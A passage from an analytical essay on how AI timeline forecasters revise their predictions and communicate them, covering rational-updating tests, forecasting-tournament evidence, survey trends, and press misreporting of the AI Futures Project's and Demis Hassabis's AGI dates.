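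| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Automated Coder | Earlier | Median from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Result |
| Lifland, November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher | Earlier | Median from about 2030 to 2027 | Result |

Most of these forecasters gave several reasons and didn't say how much each one mattered. Nine of the twelve moved their timelines earlier, usually after AI did something they hadn't expected so soon. The three moves to later dates all came in 2025, when forecasters were fixing a forecasting model or had expected a jump that didn't happen.

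The forecasters' revisions look more varied when measured in years than in odds. Cotra, Irpan and Greenblatt each changed their odds by a factor of two or three. Only Bengio's two ranges, taken literally, imply a much larger change.

The table can't show how common such moves are. It leaves out LeCun, who didn't change his mind, and many forecasters who never published a second figure. People are also more likely to write about a dramatic change of mind than about a forecast that stayed the same.

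### Long runs in one direction

Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo's first four recorded revisions were also all to earlier dates. Both may have seen a trend and reacted to only part of it each time. Yudkowsky has made this complaint about the forecasting site Metaculus, and wondered whether a prediction of the site's forecast in three years might be saner than its current forecast.

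Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examines the problem for forecasts of AI catastrophe in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He derives from conservation of expected evidence that forecasters should see at most a 50% chance of their probability ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance of its growing tenfold. If a forecaster at 10% saw a 60% chance of moving to 20%, her average future forecast would be at least 12%, so she should already be at 12% or higher.

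The same limit applies to AI timelines. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and by mid-2024 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2035. If we treat these as the same event, he should have thought in 2021 that he had at most about a 20% chance of ever moving that far. For Cotra's move from 15% to 35%, the limit is 43%. Neither move is unlikely enough to suggest bad reasoning. If Bengio really moved from 5% to 95%, the limit is about 5%, and a move that unlikely is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

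Lifland, Cotra, Irpan and Barnett were forecasting roughly the same thing and had seen the same language models and benchmark scores, so their revisions are closer to one run of surprises than to four. A rational forecaster can have one such run. It would be more suspicious if many forecasters had made such revisions about unrelated events.

Skew can also make a run likely, as it did for the forecaster waiting for a rare result. Carlsmith, for example, imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her forecast today is 42%. She will probably move up by 8 points, but the 20% chance of moving down by 32 makes her expected change zero.

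The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) give an example with a longer run of upward revisions in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. A politician will win an election if he avoids a gaffe until polling day and lose otherwise. With three weeks left and a 50% chance of a gaffe in each, his chance of winning is 12.5%. It rises to 25%, 50% and finally 100% as he gets through each week. Irpan's 2020 story about early AGI had the same structure, because many things had to go right. Someone who believed it was the only route to early AGI should have raised their probability of it after each step that succeeded.

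Carlsmith still thinks some runs of revisions in the same direction are a warning sign. Evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks an event is unlikely should normally expect to find it even less likely as evidence comes in. If they keep finding it more likely, they may have been ignoring something. His readers gave counterexamples like the politician's, and he allows for some himself.

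He suspects his own mistake was failing to imagine things he already expected. He had predicted that language models would improve quickly, yet the new ones surprised him when he used them. In an earlier report he had estimated a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to pursue plans would be built by 2070, and a 5% chance that they would cause a catastrophe by then. These estimates implied that if such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe below 8%. When he imagined facing a machine that was better than people at science and strategy, he realized he would be more worried than that.

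Timeline forecasters can do the same exercise. If someone expects next year's model to complete week-long programming projects, they can ask themselves what date they would give for AGI after watching it do so. If that date is much earlier than their current one, they should revise now. This might have helped Barnett, who didn't believe his own early forecasting model until he used ChatGPT.

But old evidence can look clearer in hindsight. One of Carlsmith's readers recalled an argument for long timelines from about 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have to stop, and progress would stall if AGI hadn't arrived by then. The doubling time turned out to be closer to 6 to 10 months, which left room for many more years of growth. So someone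 who knew about scaling in 2020 and still expected AGI to take decades hadn't necessarily ignored the evidence.

### Too much movement

Forecasters can also change their minds too often. Another of Carlsmith's readers considered a forecaster whose probability keeps switching between 20% and 30%. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and at most a seven-eighths chance of then returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore less than half a percent.

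Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a general test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a rational forecaster,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p).

People should change their minds only as much as they learn, on average. To see why this holds, take a single revision from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

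(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Conservation of expected evidence says that q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate the test. Before the tosses, an observer gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The first coin is equally likely to land either way, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

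Now take an invented forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, then 50%, 30% and 60%. Her movement is

0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.22.

Her uncertainty should have fallen by a similar amount, but it rose from 0.16 to 0.24, even though she has changed her mind a lot.

The two sides of the equation have to match only on average, and a single path can be far from the average. In the coin example, the movement is never exactly 0.1875. The invented forecaster's three moves have maximum probabilities of 40%, 71% and 50%, so a rational person could have up to a 14% chance of following exactly her path. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, someone who starts at 20% would need a movement of about 2.2, ten times hers, before one path alone was strong evidence of irrational updating. They consider that threshold conservative, but her movement would fall below even a much lower one.

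Real AI forecasts provide even less data. Greenblatt's chance of fully automated AI research by about the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. His total movement was 0.022, and his uncertainty rose by 0.005. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement across all the forecasts is at least 3. That would take more than 130 independent records like Greenblatt's, and the field has only a handful, many from people who talk to each other.

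The test works better on forecasting tournaments. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, so making large revisions seems to be a lasting habit.

Most people publish AI timelines as dates, and the test can't be applied directly to those. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be likely for some rational person. A ten-year change is a much bigger revision for someone who was sure of the decade than for someone whose forecast covers a century. If the spread of the forecast is known, a rational person's squared changes in the expected date should, on average, add up to the fall in the forecast's variance.

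Kokotajlo gave enough information for a rough check. From December 2022 to April 2026, his median went from 2027 to late 2030 and back to about mid-2029. If we treat his medians as expected dates, the squared changes add up to about 6. In December 2025 he gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which together with his median implies a variance of at least 19. The comparison is loose because a median isn't an expected date, and he had recently widened his forecast. But moving a year or two in each direction is well within his stated uncertainty.

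### Small revisions and accuracy

Some forecasters revise a little every few months, as the AI Futures Project did for much of 2025 and 2026, while others, like Irpan, wait for years. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied which habit is associated with greater accuracy, using data on 515 people and 481 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

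The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. They scored about half a standard deviation better than average, while people who made large, infrequent revisions scored about half a standard deviation worse. A typical participant made one revision per question, of 20 percentage points, while superforecasters made about four, of 11 points each.

Small revisions and frequent revisions were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small revisions had mostly started with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised frequently started no better than the rest but improved more, probably because they took in more news. Re-entering the same number didn't help, and forecasters who did this often were slightly less accurate.

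When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every participant had made smaller revisions, accuracy got worse. Revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved accuracy very slightly, and about two-thirds of the participants would have done better with larger revisions. A large revision is often a sign that the earlier forecast was poor, but a forecaster should still correct a poor forecast fully.

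The same forecasters also moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, apart from those who made small revisions. People may move both too little and too much because they react too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). If AI forecasters do the same, they will change their dates too much after an impressive demonstration and too little after something like the MATH contest.

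These results may not carry over to AGI forecasts. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and the forecasters could learn from hundreds of outcomes. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common. Lifland moved his forecast by about three years in November 2026 because of a single report, and his earlier small revisions are little help in judging whether that change was too large.

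### Eighteen months of outcomes

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

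Todd included himself. In August 2025 he had joined FRI's LEAP panel and made formal forecasts, which he says were rushed:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
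| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annual revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

His forecasts were far too slow on the first two, he thinks the next two are on track, and he may have been too optimistic about revenue. Most other people expected less than he did on both tests and on the time horizon. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annual revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Revenue was even higher than in *AI 2027*, in which the largest company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

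Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't fully checked the solution, and doing so could take years, but AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

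He gives two main reasons for being too slow. One was that he misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The other was that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

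Forecasting halfway between the two trends was a reasonable choice that turned out badly. If two trends seem equally likely, a forecast between them will be too slow if the fast one continues and too fast if it doesn't. All the forecasts also depended on the same speed of progress, so one wrong assumption about it could make many of them wrong at once. Todd's scoring is good evidence that people underestimated AI progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

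Later evidence supports the direction of most of the revisions in the table. The revisions made later in 2025 look less justified, since Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all partly or wholly reversed them within a year. The corrections to Lifland's model were still right, because an author should fix a faulty model even if later evidence happens to favour the date it gave.

Todd and most other forecasters were right not to expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who predicted economic upheaval from the benchmark scores would have been less accurate on this question than someone who ignored them.

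### What larger groups expected

AI Impacts has been asking researchers when AI will surpass people since 2016. Its surveys define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and ask people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the dates by which respondents gave it a 50% chance:

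| Survey | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed in the six years that included the releases of AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved twelve years closer. The profession seems to have ignored a trend until it became impossible to miss. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical, so new wording doesn't explain the jump.

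However, the pool of respondents changed between surveys. The 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and had nearly four times as many respondents. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks that survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. The dates therefore can't show how many individual researchers changed their minds.

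The wording of a question can change forecasts more than eight years of AI progress. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% date of 2116 from the 2023 survey, down from 2164 a year earlier. By December 2024 the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, although doing every task would seem to include doing every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. The 2054 date for solving a major mathematical problem is also hard to reconcile with the 2042 date for machines doing every task better than people.

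In 2025 and 2026, some of Metaculus's median forecasts for AGI moved to later dates, while AI was beating most people's expectations on benchmarks. Anyone who had followed Yudkowsky's suggestion and extended the site's earlier trend would have predicted earlier dates than forecasters went on to give on those questions. Part of the shift may only reflect the passing of time. Forecasters may also have decided that the benchmarks on which they had underestimated AI weren't a good guide to AGI.

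### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

A forecaster who uses a benchmark score to estimate when AGI will arrive has to assume how much work will remain after AI masters the benchmark. One forecaster may think that an AI with a perfect score is two years from AGI, and another may think it is twenty. If both predict the score correctly, they have earned equal credit, even though their dates for AGI are eighteen years apart.

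Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks it equally likely that benchmarks capture most of what AGI needs and that they miss something important. She gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance on the first view and 10% on the second, so her overall forecast is 35%. Benchmark scores then rise very quickly, which she thought had a 70% chance on the first view and a 50% chance on the second. Her belief in the first view goes from 50% to 58%, and her forecast rises only to 39%. The scores support the first view weakly, because companies can train AI to do well on tests even if the tests miss something important. Erdil's revision of January 2025 was limited for a similar reason. The ability he cared about most, staying coherent over long tasks, hadn't improved more than he expected.

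In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047. If AI reaches the software benchmark in 2028, they will have been right about the benchmark, but the nineteen years they expect between it and AGI will still depend on what they think AI lacks.

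## How to explain a changed forecast to others

A forecaster can revise a timeline for good reasons and still leave the public with a false idea of what changed. In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the destruction of humanity, in one version by seven years. His median for AGI had actually moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and he had never been confident that AI would destroy anyone in 2027. The outlets were responsible for these errors, but Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors admitted that their own presentation had made some of them easy to make.

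### What the January reports got wrong

The AI Futures Project released its rebuilt timelines model on 31 December 2025. Over the next few weeks, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc magazine covered its forecasts. On 27 January, the project published a correction that sorted the outlets' errors into three kinds.

Some reporters treated the year in the scenario as a confident prediction. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, Sheridan (2026) wrote for Inc that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and that he and his co-authors were now going back on it. But Scott Alexander had announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving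 at least that quickly. April 2027 is also the wrong date within the story, where superintelligence arrives around the start of 2028 and AI kills people only in 2030, in one of the two endings.

Reporters also compared an old modal year with a new median. AI 2027 was named for the year its authors thought most likely, and their medians were later. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028 and his median was December 2030, so anyone who compared those two figures would see an apparent delay of more than two years within a single forecast. The Washington Post took the new median from a tweet by Kokotajlo. It and three of the other outlets also compared the old modal year with a date from the new model.

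The third error involved that date. The group's website lets visitors enter their own estimates into the model and see the resulting dates. At launch, it displayed results for Eli Lifland's estimates, and reporters at the Guardian, the Independent, the Post and the Mirror presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The correction doesn't attribute this error to Inc, but Sheridan also wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034, probably based on the same display.

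The displayed date wasn't quite Lifland's view either, so if the 2034 did come from the website, it wasn't anyone's forecast. In January his own median for AGI was the start of 2035, and superintelligence would come later still. The site ran the model once, with every input set to his median estimate, which can give a very different answer from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is 10.

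The seven years between 2027 and 2034 therefore combine three different things (each year is taken at its midpoint):

| Step | Size |
|---|---|
| From Kokotajlo's old modal year, 2027, to his old median, 2028 | 1 year |
| From his old median to his new one, December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| From his new median for AGI to a model's date for superintelligence, 2034 | about 3.5 years |

Only the middle step is a change of mind, and it accounts for about a third of the total.

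### What the authors conceded, and the error in October

The AI Futures Project called the comparison of modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modal years very prominently. It pointed out that a note on the website had said whose estimates the default used, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and said that people other than journalists had found its changes of view hard to follow.

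Kokotajlo and his coauthors could have conceded more about the title of "AI 2027". Keeping the story in 2027 after his median had moved saved them a lot of rewriting, but it meant that everyone would see the modal year in the title, while only people who read the announcement would see the median.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the error after the correction. Published on 12 October 2026, it said that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034" in January 2026. Neither year was his median, and further down Voss gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The article was also out of date, because the group had moved its forecasts to earlier dates in April and slightly earlier again in August. Four weeks after the article appeared, the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After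 All".

A correction on a group's blog mostly reaches people who already read the blog, and other writers can still find the wrong figure in search results, so it is safer to make the first announcement hard to misread.

### A model statement

The January revision could have fitted into one paragraph:

> In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. It is now December 2030. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2027 and about 2050, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development. He changed his forecast mainly because his group rebuilt its forecasting model and corrected mistakes in it, and partly because progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He expects the growth of time horizons on METR's tests to slow in the next year or two, and will move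 his forecast earlier if it doesn't.

The first sentence puts the old and new medians side by side, so a reporter doesn't have to look for the old figure. Without that sentence, the easiest number to find was the one in the scenario's title. The median isn't always the right statistic. In 2024, Irpan revised only the early part of his forecast and his median stayed the same, so he needed to report the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance. A forecaster has to use the same statistic for both the old and new forecasts.

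Naming and defining the milestone keeps people from applying its date to a different event. Sheridan linked 2034 to superintelligence, but by October Voss's headline had linked it to AGI. A definition also helps readers compare Kokotajlo's forecast with one from someone who uses the same word for an easier milestone.

The range makes it harder to read December 2030 as a deadline. It also shows that 2027 is still possible, which readers wouldn't guess from an article about a delay. The upper end is approximate, because it falls after 2050 on Kokotajlo's published curve, but in December he had given only a 6% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050.

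Readers who don't know why a forecast changed will usually assume that something happened in the world. Voss attributed the January change to slow progress and "practical scaling limits". Sheridan linked it to a growing recognition of how uneven AI's abilities are, and quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, who said AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen. Anyone who accepted these explanations would have expected slow progress in 2026. But most of the delay in the model's dates came from repairs to the model. Those repairs were no reason to expect slower progress than in 2025, and people who had never relied on the model had no reason to change their own timelines because of them.

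The assumption about deliberate slowdowns dates from August, when AI Futures Project admitted that it had "not been very clear" on the point. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and a 30% chance that governments will delay it beyond 2030. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% = 35%. If she publishes the 35% one year and the 50% the next, readers will think she now expects AGI sooner, when she has only left out the chance of a government delay. To write the model statement in January, a forecaster would have had to decide whether her forecast allowed for slowdowns, which is a good reason to write such a statement.

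The assumption also protects forecasters who want AI to slow down. The AI Futures Project has published several proposals for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of the most advanced AI. If governments adopted them, AGI would probably arrive later than the group forecast, and critics could call the forecasts wrong even though the policy had caused the delay.

The last sentence of the statement lets readers check whether the forecaster follows his own reasoning. Time horizons kept growing quickly, and in April Kokotajlo moved to an earlier date, as he had said he would. Readers who hadn't seen the condition might have thought he had simply changed his mind twice in four months. Ryan Greenblatt wanted something similar from Anthropic, which had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In a Redwood Research post, he gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all,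 but wished the prediction had been more precise and had included predictions for the months before then.

### A single year or a wide range

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that even a careful statement of a forecast shouldn't center on one date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he uses Kokotajlo's forecast as his example. The only distinctive feature of its probability curve is the peak in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives just a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. His median is a better summary, but it isn't visible on the graph. Ord argues that if Kokotajlo told people "four years", nearly all of them would understand "between three and five". Yet Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within about a year and another 10% that it will take more than about 25.

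Ord would rather a policymaker conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". He admits that this undersells the forecast, but thinks it is much less misleading than "four years". He also divides the forecast by American presidential term, which gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later terms. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

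Ord's other reason for a wide range is that well-informed people have disagreed for years. Choosing a narrow range means giving very little chance that the people on the other side see things more clearly. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks that in many public arguments about timelines, people are describing different parts of a similar probability curve. One person says AI could transform the world in a few years, another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and on Ord's forecast both are right.

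A forecaster may worry that such a wide range will make people stop listening. Research on other subjects is fairly reassuring. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave people figures on topics such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. But those ranges were narrow and the figures described the present, so a forecast that runs from next year to the next century may reduce trust more.

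AI forecasts that use terms such as "soon" or "a few years" instead of numbers leave readers room to disagree about the meaning. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's correction recommended more consistent wording and pointed to the phrase "words of estimative probability". The phrase comes from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates. In 1951 his staff had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

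The best argument for a scenario set in one year is that people read it. According to Sheridan, the American vice-president, JD Vance, reportedly read *AI 2027* and later urged the Pope to provide international leadership on AI. A probability curve probably wouldn't have had the same effect. Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get critics to explain exactly where they disagreed. A detailed story is also easier to check. The AI Futures Project could check its dated predictions within a year and estimate how far events lagged behind the scenario, whereas almost nothing that happens before 2030 could contradict a range of 3 to 100 years.

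The vividness led some critics to dismiss the whole thing as fiction, and Ord expects more trouble when 2027 arrives. He argues that people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining, and that if the year passes quietly, they may dismiss everyone associated with the forecast. He offers no survey to support this, but the January coverage fits it well.

Ord calls *AI 2027* an important illustration and doesn't object to scenarios in general. Most of the confusion came from the title. The group's next big publication, *AI 2040: Plan A*, risks the same confusion because it describes a plan, not a forecast. A reader who has seen only the two titles could easily conclude that the authors have moved their date by thirteen years. Stating a scenario's probability and the authors' range in its first paragraph would take little effort. Publishing an early scenario and a late one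 together would be better, because readers couldn't mistake both for the prediction.

### Frequent revisions and crying wolf

Someone who followed the AI Futures Project only through headlines would have seen AGI or superintelligence predicted for 2027, then 2030, then 2034, and then 2027 again. When the project adopted later dates in 2025, Marketing AI Institute summarized its view as a "new consensus" that AGI "will arrive around 2030". The institute also reported that some sceptics claimed victory, including Gary Marcus, who complained that the United States was still building national policy around a flawed timeline.

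If a forecaster gives an early date a one-in-five chance and the date passes quietly, the forecast wasn't a false alarm, because the forecaster expected that outcome four times out of five. But people who thought the prediction was certain will see it as one, so it matters whether they hear the probability along with the date.

An experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that stating a forecast's uncertainty can help. Participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Decisions were worse when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no clear difference. Telling participants how uncertain the forecast was improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

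Revising a forecast can also make people trust it less. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn found that people trusted snow forecasts less when they changed from one day to the next, but that inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did. A forecaster who keeps an old number to look steady would therefore risk losing more trust than by changing it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a forecaster who changes a snow forecast can show the next day that the change was right. Someone who revises an AGI date may lose trust years before anyone can check the revision against the outcome.

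People also tend to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen's *Forecasting forecasts* (2015) found this among participants who were told that an expert had changed a probability. Revisions to a well-made forecast shouldn't follow that pattern on average, but many readers in January probably took the delay as the first of several. The next revision went the other way, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

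Publishing on a schedule should make each revision less dramatic. The group began its August update by saying that its timelines hadn't changed much, and said it intended to update its forecasts regularly. Forecasters who publish only after large changes never get to report that little has changed. Regular updates are also a natural place to repeat the definition, range and assumptions, which most readers will have forgotten.

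The November update was less careful, at least in its title. The group wrote that it wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent. Its forecasters did expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, but they were less sure that AGI would arrive by then. "Looks like" is a slight hedge, but the title gives no probability and leaves out the assumption about slowdowns, and "intelligence explosion" could mean several different milestones. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, the title will be very easy to quote against the group.

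### Hassabis and the wording of urgency

Forecasters who think AI is dangerous or important have a reason to sound urgent. *AI 2027* was written partly to "wake up the world", according to an interview by 80,000 Hours. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, faces the same temptation with a much larger audience, and he has given many dates.

Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares two of Hassabis's forecasts as though they came from different men. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports an earlier forecast, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports one from a podcast. The latest comes from a *Wall Street Journal* magazine profile, which Tom's Guide covers in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

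| Date | Hassabis's estimate for AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance in the next 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | 5 to 10 years away | 2031–2036 |
| Spring 2026, podcast | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
| Soon after Google's May 2026 conference, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

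Between January and October, the middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Marcus objected to a smaller change, between Davos and Stanford, and sided with the more cautious Hassabis. Changing one's mind in four months isn't a fault, and the two ranges meet in 2031. It is harder to say how far he moved, because only the first estimate comes with a numerical probability. Saying there is a 50% chance of AGI in the next 5 to 10 years is a weaker claim than saying AGI is 5 to 10 years away.

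The reports also disagree about his earlier estimate. Free Press Journal (2026) notes that the *Wall Street Journal* put it at three to five years, while other outlets reported longer estimates. According to The Decoder, his assessment in the spring hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take twenty years. By October he was saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

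Even his test for AGI varies between reports. At Davos he said that AGI must have physical skills and all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to invent something like general relativity. In Free Press Journal's account of the October profile, the test is whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the AI knows only what people knew in 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. He may have given both versions, but a reader of either article would think there was only one.

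Tom's Guide also reports that Hassabis acknowledged he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He had ended Google's conference in May by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that his team had debated the line "back and forth" and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought.

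Hassabis can sincerely believe a forecast and still choose when and how to state it for effect. Nothing in these reports shows that he changed a date to alarm anyone. His remark about urgent language, which Tom's Guide paraphrases, was about his wording, not his numbers, and at Davos he had objected to people using AGI as a marketing term. But he made the singularity remark at the end of two hours of product announcements, and he remains Alphabet's chief scientist, although he gave up the daily running of DeepMind in August. Once listeners know that he chooses some of his words to get a reaction, they can't easily tell how much of the move from "5 to 10 years" to "2 to 3" reflects new evidence. He gave reasons, mainly that AI agents and coding tools had started to work well, but he didn't say how much they shortened his forecast.

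Flat wording can mislead too. An official who hears "a 10% chance by 2027" in the tone of a routine briefing may treat it like any other unlikely event, even though a 10% chance of something so large deserves immediate attention. Forecasters have good reason to say so, but they can do that without changing the date they forecast.

Ord compares the situation to that of a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't do nothing just because there is an 80% chance of a quiet year, and can't wait for certainty, because by then it will be too late for most precautions. A scientist who tries to get the town to prepare by saying the volcano *will* erupt has an 80% chance of looking foolish a year later, when the danger may be just as great. The scientist would do better to state the 20% chance and emphasize the evacuation plan.

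Ord tries to talk about AI in this way. He recommends that governments prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because they are least ready for it. According to Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord's median is still 2038, but he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.
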